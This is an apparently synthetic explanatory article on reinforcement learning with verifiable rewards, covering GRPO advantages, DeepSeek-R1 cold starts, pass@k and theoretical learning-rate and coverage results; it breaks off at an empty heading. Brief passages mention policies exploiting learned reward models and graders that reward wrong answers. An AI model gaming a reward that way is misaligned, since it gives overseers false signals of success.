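# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after a cold start: how language models improve and where progress stops

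## How a language model is trained on its own scored attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model tries the task several times, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers first used the method at scale for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. They have since extended it to repairing software, searching documents and operating office applications. The current wave began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers repeatedly ask how good a model must already be to learn from its own attempts, and why the gains stop in some training runs and continue in others.

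Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They may then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example solutions. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, describes SFT as learning from a static dataset, while reinforcement learning uses responses that the changing model has just produced.

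In reinforcement learning, the model is called the "policy". Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every response it could write, and training shifts those probabilities. The base model is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. Some base models come straight from pretraining and others have already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a difference that matters a good deal when comparing results.

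### One training step

A single step runs like this:

1. The trainer draws a task from a pool, say a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The current policy makes a group of attempts at it. The model picks each token partly by chance, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader gives each attempt a score, the reward.
4. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that attempt did than the rest of its group.
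5. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and the tokens in below-average attempts less probable.

The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Real runs handle many tasks at once. Each training step for R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's two R1 models, used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, according to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million attempts.

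The algorithm DeepSeek used for the conversion from reward to advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

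$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If only the first of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The success is 0.75 above the mean, and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.43. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

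Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternatives to GRPO's update rule, notes that the estimate depends on this convention and that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all four attempts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

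Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much different tasks count. When the model gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the rare attempt with the opposite result gets an advantage that is larger in size. With rewards of 1 and 0, a success gets +1 if half the attempts in its group succeed. A lone success among sixteen attempts gets about +3.9, and a lone failure gets about −3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among the algorithm's biases.

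GRPO, as used here, applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, and penalizes a sound opening in a failed solution as much as the mistake that made it fail. The method relies on many attempts to correct for this, since helpful steps tend to appear more often in successful ones.

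Two mechanisms limit how far the updates change the policy. The first is clipping. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each, so by the last batch the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts. GRPO takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one and clips it, which removes the incentive to move further once the ratio leaves a set range. The second mechanism is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero the penalty was light, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

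### Environments, tasks and graders

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training material for them, and found that the industry has no fixed boundary between an "environment" and a "task". They use "environment" to mean the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. They use "task" to mean an instruction to achieve something from a given starting situation, together with a grader that decides whether the model achieved it. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. A reward is verifiable when it comes from a mechanical check.

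One mathematics problem in *DeepSeek-R1* defines a quantity $S_n$ for each positive integer $n$ and asks for the only $n$ at which $S_n$ is an integer. The answer is 12. The model must write its final answer in a prescribed place, such as a box, so that a grader can find it and compare it with 12. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The grader does not check the working, so a lucky guess scores as well as a proof. DeepSeek's pool held about 26,000 such mathematics questions. The company left out proofs because it found their correctness too hard to determine.

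Training a model to repair software requires a more complex setup. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) used tasks built from real Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The environment is an isolated computer holding a snapshot of the project's code, and the instruction is a bug report in ordinary language. The model can run shell commands, search and open files, replace lines of code, and submit its work. The grader then runs the project's tests, which usually fall into two sets, defined in the prompts in *SWE-World* (2026). Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests already passed and must keep passing. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the submitted code passes every test in both sets and 0 otherwise.

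A mechanical check can still score an attempt wrongly. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and threw out tasks whose results varied. SWE-Master left attempts out of the update when the isolated computer had failed to start, since a zero would have penalized the model for the computer's failure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports a similar problem in a project that trained a model to paint with code, where image-rendering timeouts scored zero, as if they were bad paintings, until the developer excluded them.

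The mathematics problem and the repository also differ in how many turns an attempt takes. A mathematics problem is usually single-turn, so the model reads the question and writes one response. Barber and Denain remark that most mathematics tasks hardly need an environment. In the repository, each action changes what the model sees next. It might list the files, open one to read the code, run a test, and then look in a different file because of the error message. The word game Wordle, which OpenEnv's maintainers use as a tutorial, is a simpler multi-turn task. The model has six tries to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right.

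Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish single-turn tasks from interactive ones. A single-turn task is a decision problem with one step, and training maximises the expected reward of one response. An interactive task has many steps and a state that changes in response to each action, and the model observes only part of that state. Training then maximises the expected sum of rewards over all the steps. In the tasks of Golubev and colleagues, every reward before the end is zero, so dozens of actions share a single score of 1 or 0. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole attempt, which is much coarser feedback for these tasks than for an algebra solution. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for this kind of training, records each interaction step as a separate unit, partly so that developers can reward intermediate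 steps as well.

### Cold start: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

A policy that has never used a repository's tools or written a long solution may at first fail for trivial reasons. Developers therefore often train it briefly before reinforcement learning, usually with SFT on a modest number of worked solutions. This step is called a "cold start". DeepSeek used a cold start for R1 but not for R1-Zero.

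DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but had not gone through SFT. The only instruction in the prompt was to put the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The reward gave equal weight to using the tags and to getting a correct result, which was checked by matching the answer or running test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them.

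On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The responses also grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking, though no example had shown the model how to do either.

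The training had drawbacks outside mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, while the pretrained model it started from scored 58.6.

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained in four stages. It first collected thousands of cold-start examples, which were long solutions in a conversational first-person style, and kept only those that were readable and had correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples produced an intermediate model, Dev1. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language, and produced Dev2. For the third stage, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and mixed in other material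 such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on the resulting 800,000 or so samples to produce Dev3. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which combined verifiable rewards with learned models of human preference.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by a model) |
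|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start made R1's answers more readable and improved how well it followed instructions, but it did not raise final mathematics scores overall. R1 finished two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek describes the motive for the cold start as "primarily product-driven". In a side experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, the language reward kept the model's language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

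The table is not a controlled test of cold starts, since the two pipelines differed in rewards, data and number of stages. Dev1 scored 59.0 on AIME after only SFT on a few thousand examples, while the pretrained model scored 15.6 at the start of R1-Zero's run. But DeepSeek had made many of those examples by sampling solutions from R1-Zero and having another model and human annotators clean them up, so much of what the cold start supplied came from earlier reinforcement learning.

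R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this data with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In early trials, smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME, and their responses became longer and repetitive. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. Size seems to matter less than whether the model can already produce solutions worth reinforcing.

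For interactive tasks, the case for a cold start is more practical, because it teaches the model to write valid commands. Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had already had general SFT but solved only 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, mainly because it formatted commands badly. They ran the model ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned it on those, leaving out turns that had caused formatting errors. This fine-tuning, which used no examples from a stronger model, raised the score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. *MemRetriever* (2026), which trains a model to search a long memory, gives the same rationale for its supervised warm start: once the policy can write valid tool calls, GRPO can improve its decisions instead of its basic formatting.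 *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) also trains a model for web research with a "cold-start" round of SFT, followed by GRPO with 16 attempts per question.

### Why researchers speak of hill climbing

Imagine every possible setting of the model's parameters as a point on a landscape, with height equal to the average reward the policy would earn there. Training looks for higher ground by small steps from wherever it stands. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward and $\alpha$ for the step size, the basic rule, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes it, is

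$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla J(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ points in the direction of steepest ascent. Computing it exactly for a language model is infeasible because it would require summing over every response the model might write, so the trainer estimates it from a sample. For each sampled attempt, REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm from which GRPO descends, finds the change in parameters that would make the attempt more likely and weights that change by the attempt's reward minus a baseline, as Zhang and colleagues explain. GRPO uses its advantage as the weight.

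The sum includes only attempts that the current policy has produced, so a solution the model never writes contributes nothing, however high its reward would have been. SFT doesn't have this limit, because someone else can add that solution to the training set.

Training can make rare behaviors common. R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" in its reasoning early in training. It used the word occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequently after step 8,000. A rare but useful habit is reinforced each time it appears in a successful attempt, so it becomes more common. Progress on easier tasks can also bring harder ones within reach, which is why one of the people Barber and Denain interviewed recommended including some tasks that the model currently never solves. But each improvement has to start from something the model already does at least occasionally.

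### Measuring success with one attempt or many

How often "now and then" is can be measured. The pass rate on a task is the share of attempts that succeed. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimate that is now usual. Make $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ that succeed. Then

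$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the proportion of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. In the group of four with one success, pass@1 is 1/4. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no success, so pass@2 is 1/2.

The average over problems hides a lot. Chen and colleagues showed three programming problems on which their model, Codex, had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. From those figures one can work out the chance of at least one success in a longer series:

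| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

At $k = 1$, pass@$k$ reflects the model's reliability, and as $k$ grows it approaches coverage, the range of problems the model can solve within $k$ attempts. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 with a low sampling temperature, which makes the output more predictable, and the best pass@100 with a high one. A high pass@100 is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of the hundred attempts is right, but in reinforcement learning the grader identifies the correct attempts.

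Even well-trained models solve more problems with several attempts than with one. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt and 90.0% within 64 attempts. In the software-repair experiment of Golubev and colleagues, the full training raised pass@1 from 11.4% to 39.0% and pass@10 from 31.0% to 58.4%, so the final model did better with one attempt than the original had done with ten.

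## When scored attempts can improve a model, in theory

On one of the three Codex problems, the model had a success probability of 0.005 per attempt. There is a 92% chance that all 16 attempts at such a problem fail, and a group in which every attempt scores the same gives GRPO no learning signal. Theorists have worked out how often this happens, how quickly a rare success becomes common once it appears, and how much the base model limits the outcome. Their mathematical models leave out most of what happens in a real training run, but they give exact relationships between the starting pass rate and how much training it takes to raise it.

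### The chance that a group gives a signal

Suppose the policy succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. In a group of $N$ attempts (the $G$ of GRPO's formula), all succeed with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. GRPO learns something only in the remaining cases, so the chance of a signal is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
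|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, all 16 attempts fail in about 984 of every 1,000 groups, so those groups provide no learning signal. When the pass rate $p$ is very small, the chance that a group of $N$ attempts provides a signal is roughly $Np$, so doubling the group size roughly doubles that chance. Easy tasks waste attempts too. At a pass rate of 0.95, the model succeeds on all 16 attempts in 44% of groups, which also provide no signal.

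In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also calculated the average number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure. At a pass rate of $p$, it is $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$, which is 3 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 100 when $p$ is 0.01. A 90% chance of seeing both at a pass rate of 0.01 requires 229 attempts. In a training run that used groups of 8 attempts and started from the pretrained mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of groups with no success peaked near 95% early on. The share of attempts that contributed to an update was always below 60% and had fallen to about 20% by iteration 1,000. Li and colleagues then moved attempts from easy tasks to hard ones, giving some tasks as many as 93. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by two to four points with no increase in the total number of attempts.

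A model can fail every attempt in a group even when the task is within its reach. A problem with pass rate $p$ produces no successes in $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$ (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). At a pass rate of 5%, all 8 attempts fail about two times in three. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, the pass rate could be as high as about 0.29%, at 95% confidence (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). A developer who discards every task after one group of failed attempts will therefore discard many the model could have learned.

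The formula also helps explain why a modest cold start can matter so much for interactive tasks. If a software repair takes 20 decisions and fails when any of them is wrong, a model that gets each decision right 70% of the time has a pass rate of $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, and about one in 80 groups of 16 attempts gives a signal. At 80% per decision, the pass rate is 1.2% and one group in six gives a signal. At 90%, the pass rate is 12% and seven groups in eight do. Real agents can sometimes recover from a wrong decision, which reduces the effect.

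### How fast the pass rate grows

The simplest policy that can learn has one adjustable number, a logit $z$, which sets the pass rate through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a pass rate of 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is $p$ itself, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Let training move $z$ at a speed equal to that slope, choosing the unit of time so that the step size drops out. Then

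$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice in the growth rate of the pass rate, once because the gradient is small when nearly all attempts have the same result, and again because a given change in the logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. Growth is fastest at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 640 times slower at 0.01 or 0.99, so the learning curve is S-shaped.

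When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so $p$ grows at a rate of roughly $p^2$. At that rate, climbing from $p_0$ to $p$ takes a time of $1/p_0 - 1/p$. This is about $1/p_0$ when $p$ is much larger than $p_0$, so starting ten times lower takes about ten times as long.

GRPO shortens the wait by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which for rewards of 1 and 0 is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the new rate for the probability of failure, and by symmetry it has the same form for success:

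$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = [p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

Near zero this is about $p^{3/2}$, and the wait grows only as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$. Integrating both rates exactly gives the time needed to reach a pass rate of one half:

| Starting pass rate | Plain policy gradient | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 |
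| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 |

The units are arbitrary. Since developers choose a step size for each algorithm separately, the useful comparison is down each column.

The right-hand column is too optimistic for very rare successes, because it assumes that the trainer knows the true mean and standard deviation. A real group supplies only noisy estimates of both, and sometimes no signal at all (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026). *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) works out the correction for finite groups. In the ideal case, GRPO multiplies the plain gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 32 at a pass rate of 0.001. With a group of $N$ attempts, the multiplier levels off at $\sqrt{N-1}$. For a group of 16 that is 3.9, the advantage of a lone success among 16 attempts. The time for the pass rate to rise from 0.001 to one half is then about 270 instead of 63.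 Below a starting pass rate $p_0$ of roughly $1/N$, this time again grows in proportion to $1/p_0$.

Other update rules change the weighting further. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms maximize different functions of the pass rate $p$. The plain policy gradient maximizes $p$, idealized GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its successful attempts, maximizes approximately $\log p$. The slope of the logarithm is $1/p$, so rare successes get far more weight. In the one-logit model, this means that when $p$ is near zero, it grows at a rate proportional to itself, so the wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$.

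*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an algorithm on this idea, dividing the update by the group's success rate instead of its standard deviation. The algorithm outperformed GRPO on every model and task tested. But with $N$ attempts, the extra weight cannot exceed about $N$, and a group with no success still produces no update. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions, since they all have the same optimum on a single question. But the choice matters when questions compete for the same parameters, and it affects how long learning takes.

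Late in training, near the top of the S-curve, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ under the plain gradient and, as Rad and colleagues calculate, to $1/t^2$ under GRPO's ideal rate. The pass rate therefore rises more and more slowly even while it is heading for 100%, so a flattening curve is weak evidence of a lower ceiling.

### The pull of the base model

Where a run penalizes drift from a reference policy, usually the base model, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference policy's probability of writing response $y$ to a given prompt, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

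$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, makes $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ equal to $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

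$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, enough to lift a pass rate of 0.1% to 96%. A pass rate of one in a million would reach only 2%. A response with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the reward and however light the penalty.

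Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same form for GRPO with a penalty. Each round reweights the reference policy exponentially, with weights that depend on the previous round's pass rate instead of the raw rewards. DeepSeek loosened this limit by regularly updating R1-Zero's reference copy.

In Rad and colleagues' model, a task with no initial chance of success never improves. They infer that reinforcement learning cannot reliably take a language model beyond what its base model can already do. Strictly speaking, though, a language model has some chance of producing every finite response, because the softmax it uses to choose each token gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. In the one-logit model, any initial chance of success above zero eventually leads to a pass rate of 100%.

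The practical limit is how many attempts the trainer can run. Even if R1-Zero had spent its whole run on the mathematics questions in its pool, it would have made only about 205 attempts at each. A question with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 2% chance of producing a single success, unless progress on other questions raised its pass rate. For that run, 1 in 10,000 was nearly the same as zero, but a hundred times as many attempts would have raised the chance of a success to about 87%.

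Some sampling settings do reduce the probability of certain responses to exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues sampled from the model's full distribution in training but tested it with top-p sampling at 0.95, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. As a result, some unlikely responses that the model could produce in training were impossible in testing.

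The penalty also affects which of several good solutions the model keeps. Under the formula above, successful responses keep the proportions they had in the base model, but without the penalty the most common one tends to displace the others. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this with a softmax policy that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same reward and the third less. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the one that is more likely at the start gains more at every step, and the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing.

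With small groups and large steps, the outcome also depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two good actions equally likely ended with very different policies, depending on which action the first few samples happened to include. Geodesic stresses that this toy model does not prove that language models behave the same way. A policy that drops its second-best method loses no reward on the task it is training on, but it may need that method for a different task.

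### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng and colleagues modeled how such losses and gains carry over to new problems. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, from a fixed library and then writes an answer using that strategy. The attempt succeeds if the strategy is valid for the problem and the answer is correct.

Each stage is a softmax over linear scores. The model represents a problem as a list of numerical features that never change, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. Cheng and colleagues also assume that:

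- training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps;
- the training problems' features don't overlap with one another (linear independence is enough);
- some setting of the weights separates right from wrong answers on all the training problems;
- the penalty for leaving the base model is very small but not zero.

A new problem $x'$ can share features with the training problems $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Write $c_i$ for its overlap with $x_i$. After training for a time $t$, the probability of choosing strategy $z$ on the new problem is

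$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

If training makes a strategy ten times as likely on one training problem, and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy's probability on the new problem is multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. When training has converged and the penalty is close to zero, only the strategies with the most overlap-weighted support from the training problems remain, in the same proportions to each other as in the base model.

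Suppose a base model tries exhaustive search on a new problem 80% of the time, algebraic simplification 19.9% and a symmetry argument 0.1%, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. On the training problems, algebra and symmetry succeed equally often, and search succeeds less often. After training, the model has the same three strategies, but it uses algebra 99.5% of the time, symmetry 0.5% and search never. If only the symmetry argument solves the new problem, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 72%. If only exhaustive search solves it, the chance of solving it in a single attempt falls from 80% to zero.

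Cheng and colleagues extend this to whole benchmarks, again assuming that a valid strategy always yields a correct answer. Coverage at $N$ attempts depends mostly on problems whose pass rate is around $1/N$. For $N = 1{,}024$, their theorem implies that coverage falls by more than 10 percentage points if the base model's pass rate was above 0.29% on all but 5% of the problems and training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems. Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the base model's pass rate was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of the problems and training leaves no more than 5% of the problems at or below 0.29%. The average pass rate can go up in either case, and coverage moved both ways in their experiments.

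In the same theoretical model, a cold start using SFT on worked solutions ends up favoring the demonstrated strategies that have the most support, even if other valid ones were available. Reinforcement learning rewards every valid strategy the policy samples, including ones that no example showed. A narrow set of examples could therefore make a language model reliable quickly but also make its other methods rare, which would leave later reinforcement learning with less to select from.

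The theoretical model has a fixed library of strategies, so no new strategy can appear. The theorem proves that reweighting existing strategies can widen coverage on its own. Experiments are needed to find out whether real language models also assemble new strategies during training. The benchmark result also assumes perfect execution, which excludes another likely source of improvement. A language model that learns to make fewer arithmetic mistakes can solve more problems without changing how it chooses strategies.

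### The cost of searching from a base model

GRPO waits for successes to turn up by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether an algorithm that searches deliberately could avoid this wait. They measure the starting point by a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best penalized policy $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any response above its probability in the base model:

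$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is roughly the number of responses we must draw from the base model to get a very good one. For a single task with rewards of 1 and 0 and a light penalty, it is close to $1/p_0$, which also set the waiting time in the one-logit model.

The answer depends on what is scarce. If grading is the expensive part, deliberate search helps a great deal. An earlier method called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploration, needs a number of graded responses that depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, but not on the coverage coefficient. Computation is different. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reaches the model by drawing samples from it needs, up to constant factors, at least

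$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second term reflects the penalty, since the optimum never raises a response's probability by more than that factor. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class it is training, as well as from the base model.

A good base model can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few graded responses and whose running time grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Under further assumptions, exploring step by step requires coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, which can be a much weaker requirement. A model might give each step of a 50-step solution a reasonable probability yet almost never write the whole solution. Exploring this way requires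 returning to a partial solution and trying several continuations, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do.

All of this applies to policies with fixed features and a linear final layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large network can behave roughly this way and offer the result as a starting point for studying the general case.

If coverage matters this much, developers need to know which pretrained models have it. The usual measure of pretraining is cross-entropy loss, which tracks how well a model predicts the next token on average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this average can be misleading, and define a coverage profile instead. Draw responses from a source $\pi$ that often answers well, and count the share that the model $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times less likely than the source does:

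$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A low value is good. If the source gives a response a probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 1,000. The response counts as missing if the model gets 100 attempts, but not if it gets 10,000.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model makes $N$ attempts and a grader picks the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". They also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it improves cross-entropy. But in their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as the model kept getting closer to its training distribution on average. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the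 best one for solving problems in many attempts, so it may not be the best place to start reinforcement learning. If the pretraining text rarely contains good answers to a kind of task, fitting that text more closely is unlikely to give the model good coverage of the task.

### What the simplifying assumptions leave out

The one-logit model's most important omission is transfer between tasks. It treats each task alone, so the long waits in the table above do not account for any help from progress on easier tasks. The strategy-selection model of Cheng and colleagues includes transfer, but its features are fixed, so training cannot change which problems it represents as similar, whereas a real network can change its internal representations as it learns.

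Real training also differs from an analysis that assumes exact gradients and tiny steps. Actual updates are estimated from finite samples and can be large, and clipping then removes some of the incentive to raise a rare token's probability further. An unlucky early batch may make a useful behavior less likely when the exact gradient would have made it more likely.

The growth equations also assume that the grader is right. Rad and colleagues drop that assumption, and the result then depends on the share of correct attempts the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. If it accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones, the difference is 0.7 and the pass rate still rises to 100%, only more slowly. If it accepts a larger share of incorrect attempts than of correct ones, training lowers the pass rate to zero. Their version assumes that the grader is equally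 likely to accept any incorrect attempt. In practice, a grader may accept one kind of wrong answer every time, and that kind then earns more reward on average than a right answer that it accepts 90% of the time.

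## Small models trained from scratch, and how much starting ability they need

Every calculation in the last section began with a pass rate, but for most language models nobody can say where that pass rate came from. Developers pretrain on so much web text that they cannot count how often it demonstrated a particular skill. Several research groups have therefore pretrained small models on text they chose or wrote before applying reinforcement learning, so that they can change one part of a model's training and run the experiment again. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses random chains of rewriting steps in an invented alphabet of 20 characters. Other studies use arithmetic problems, chess games or ordinary web pages.

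### Counting the groups that succeed

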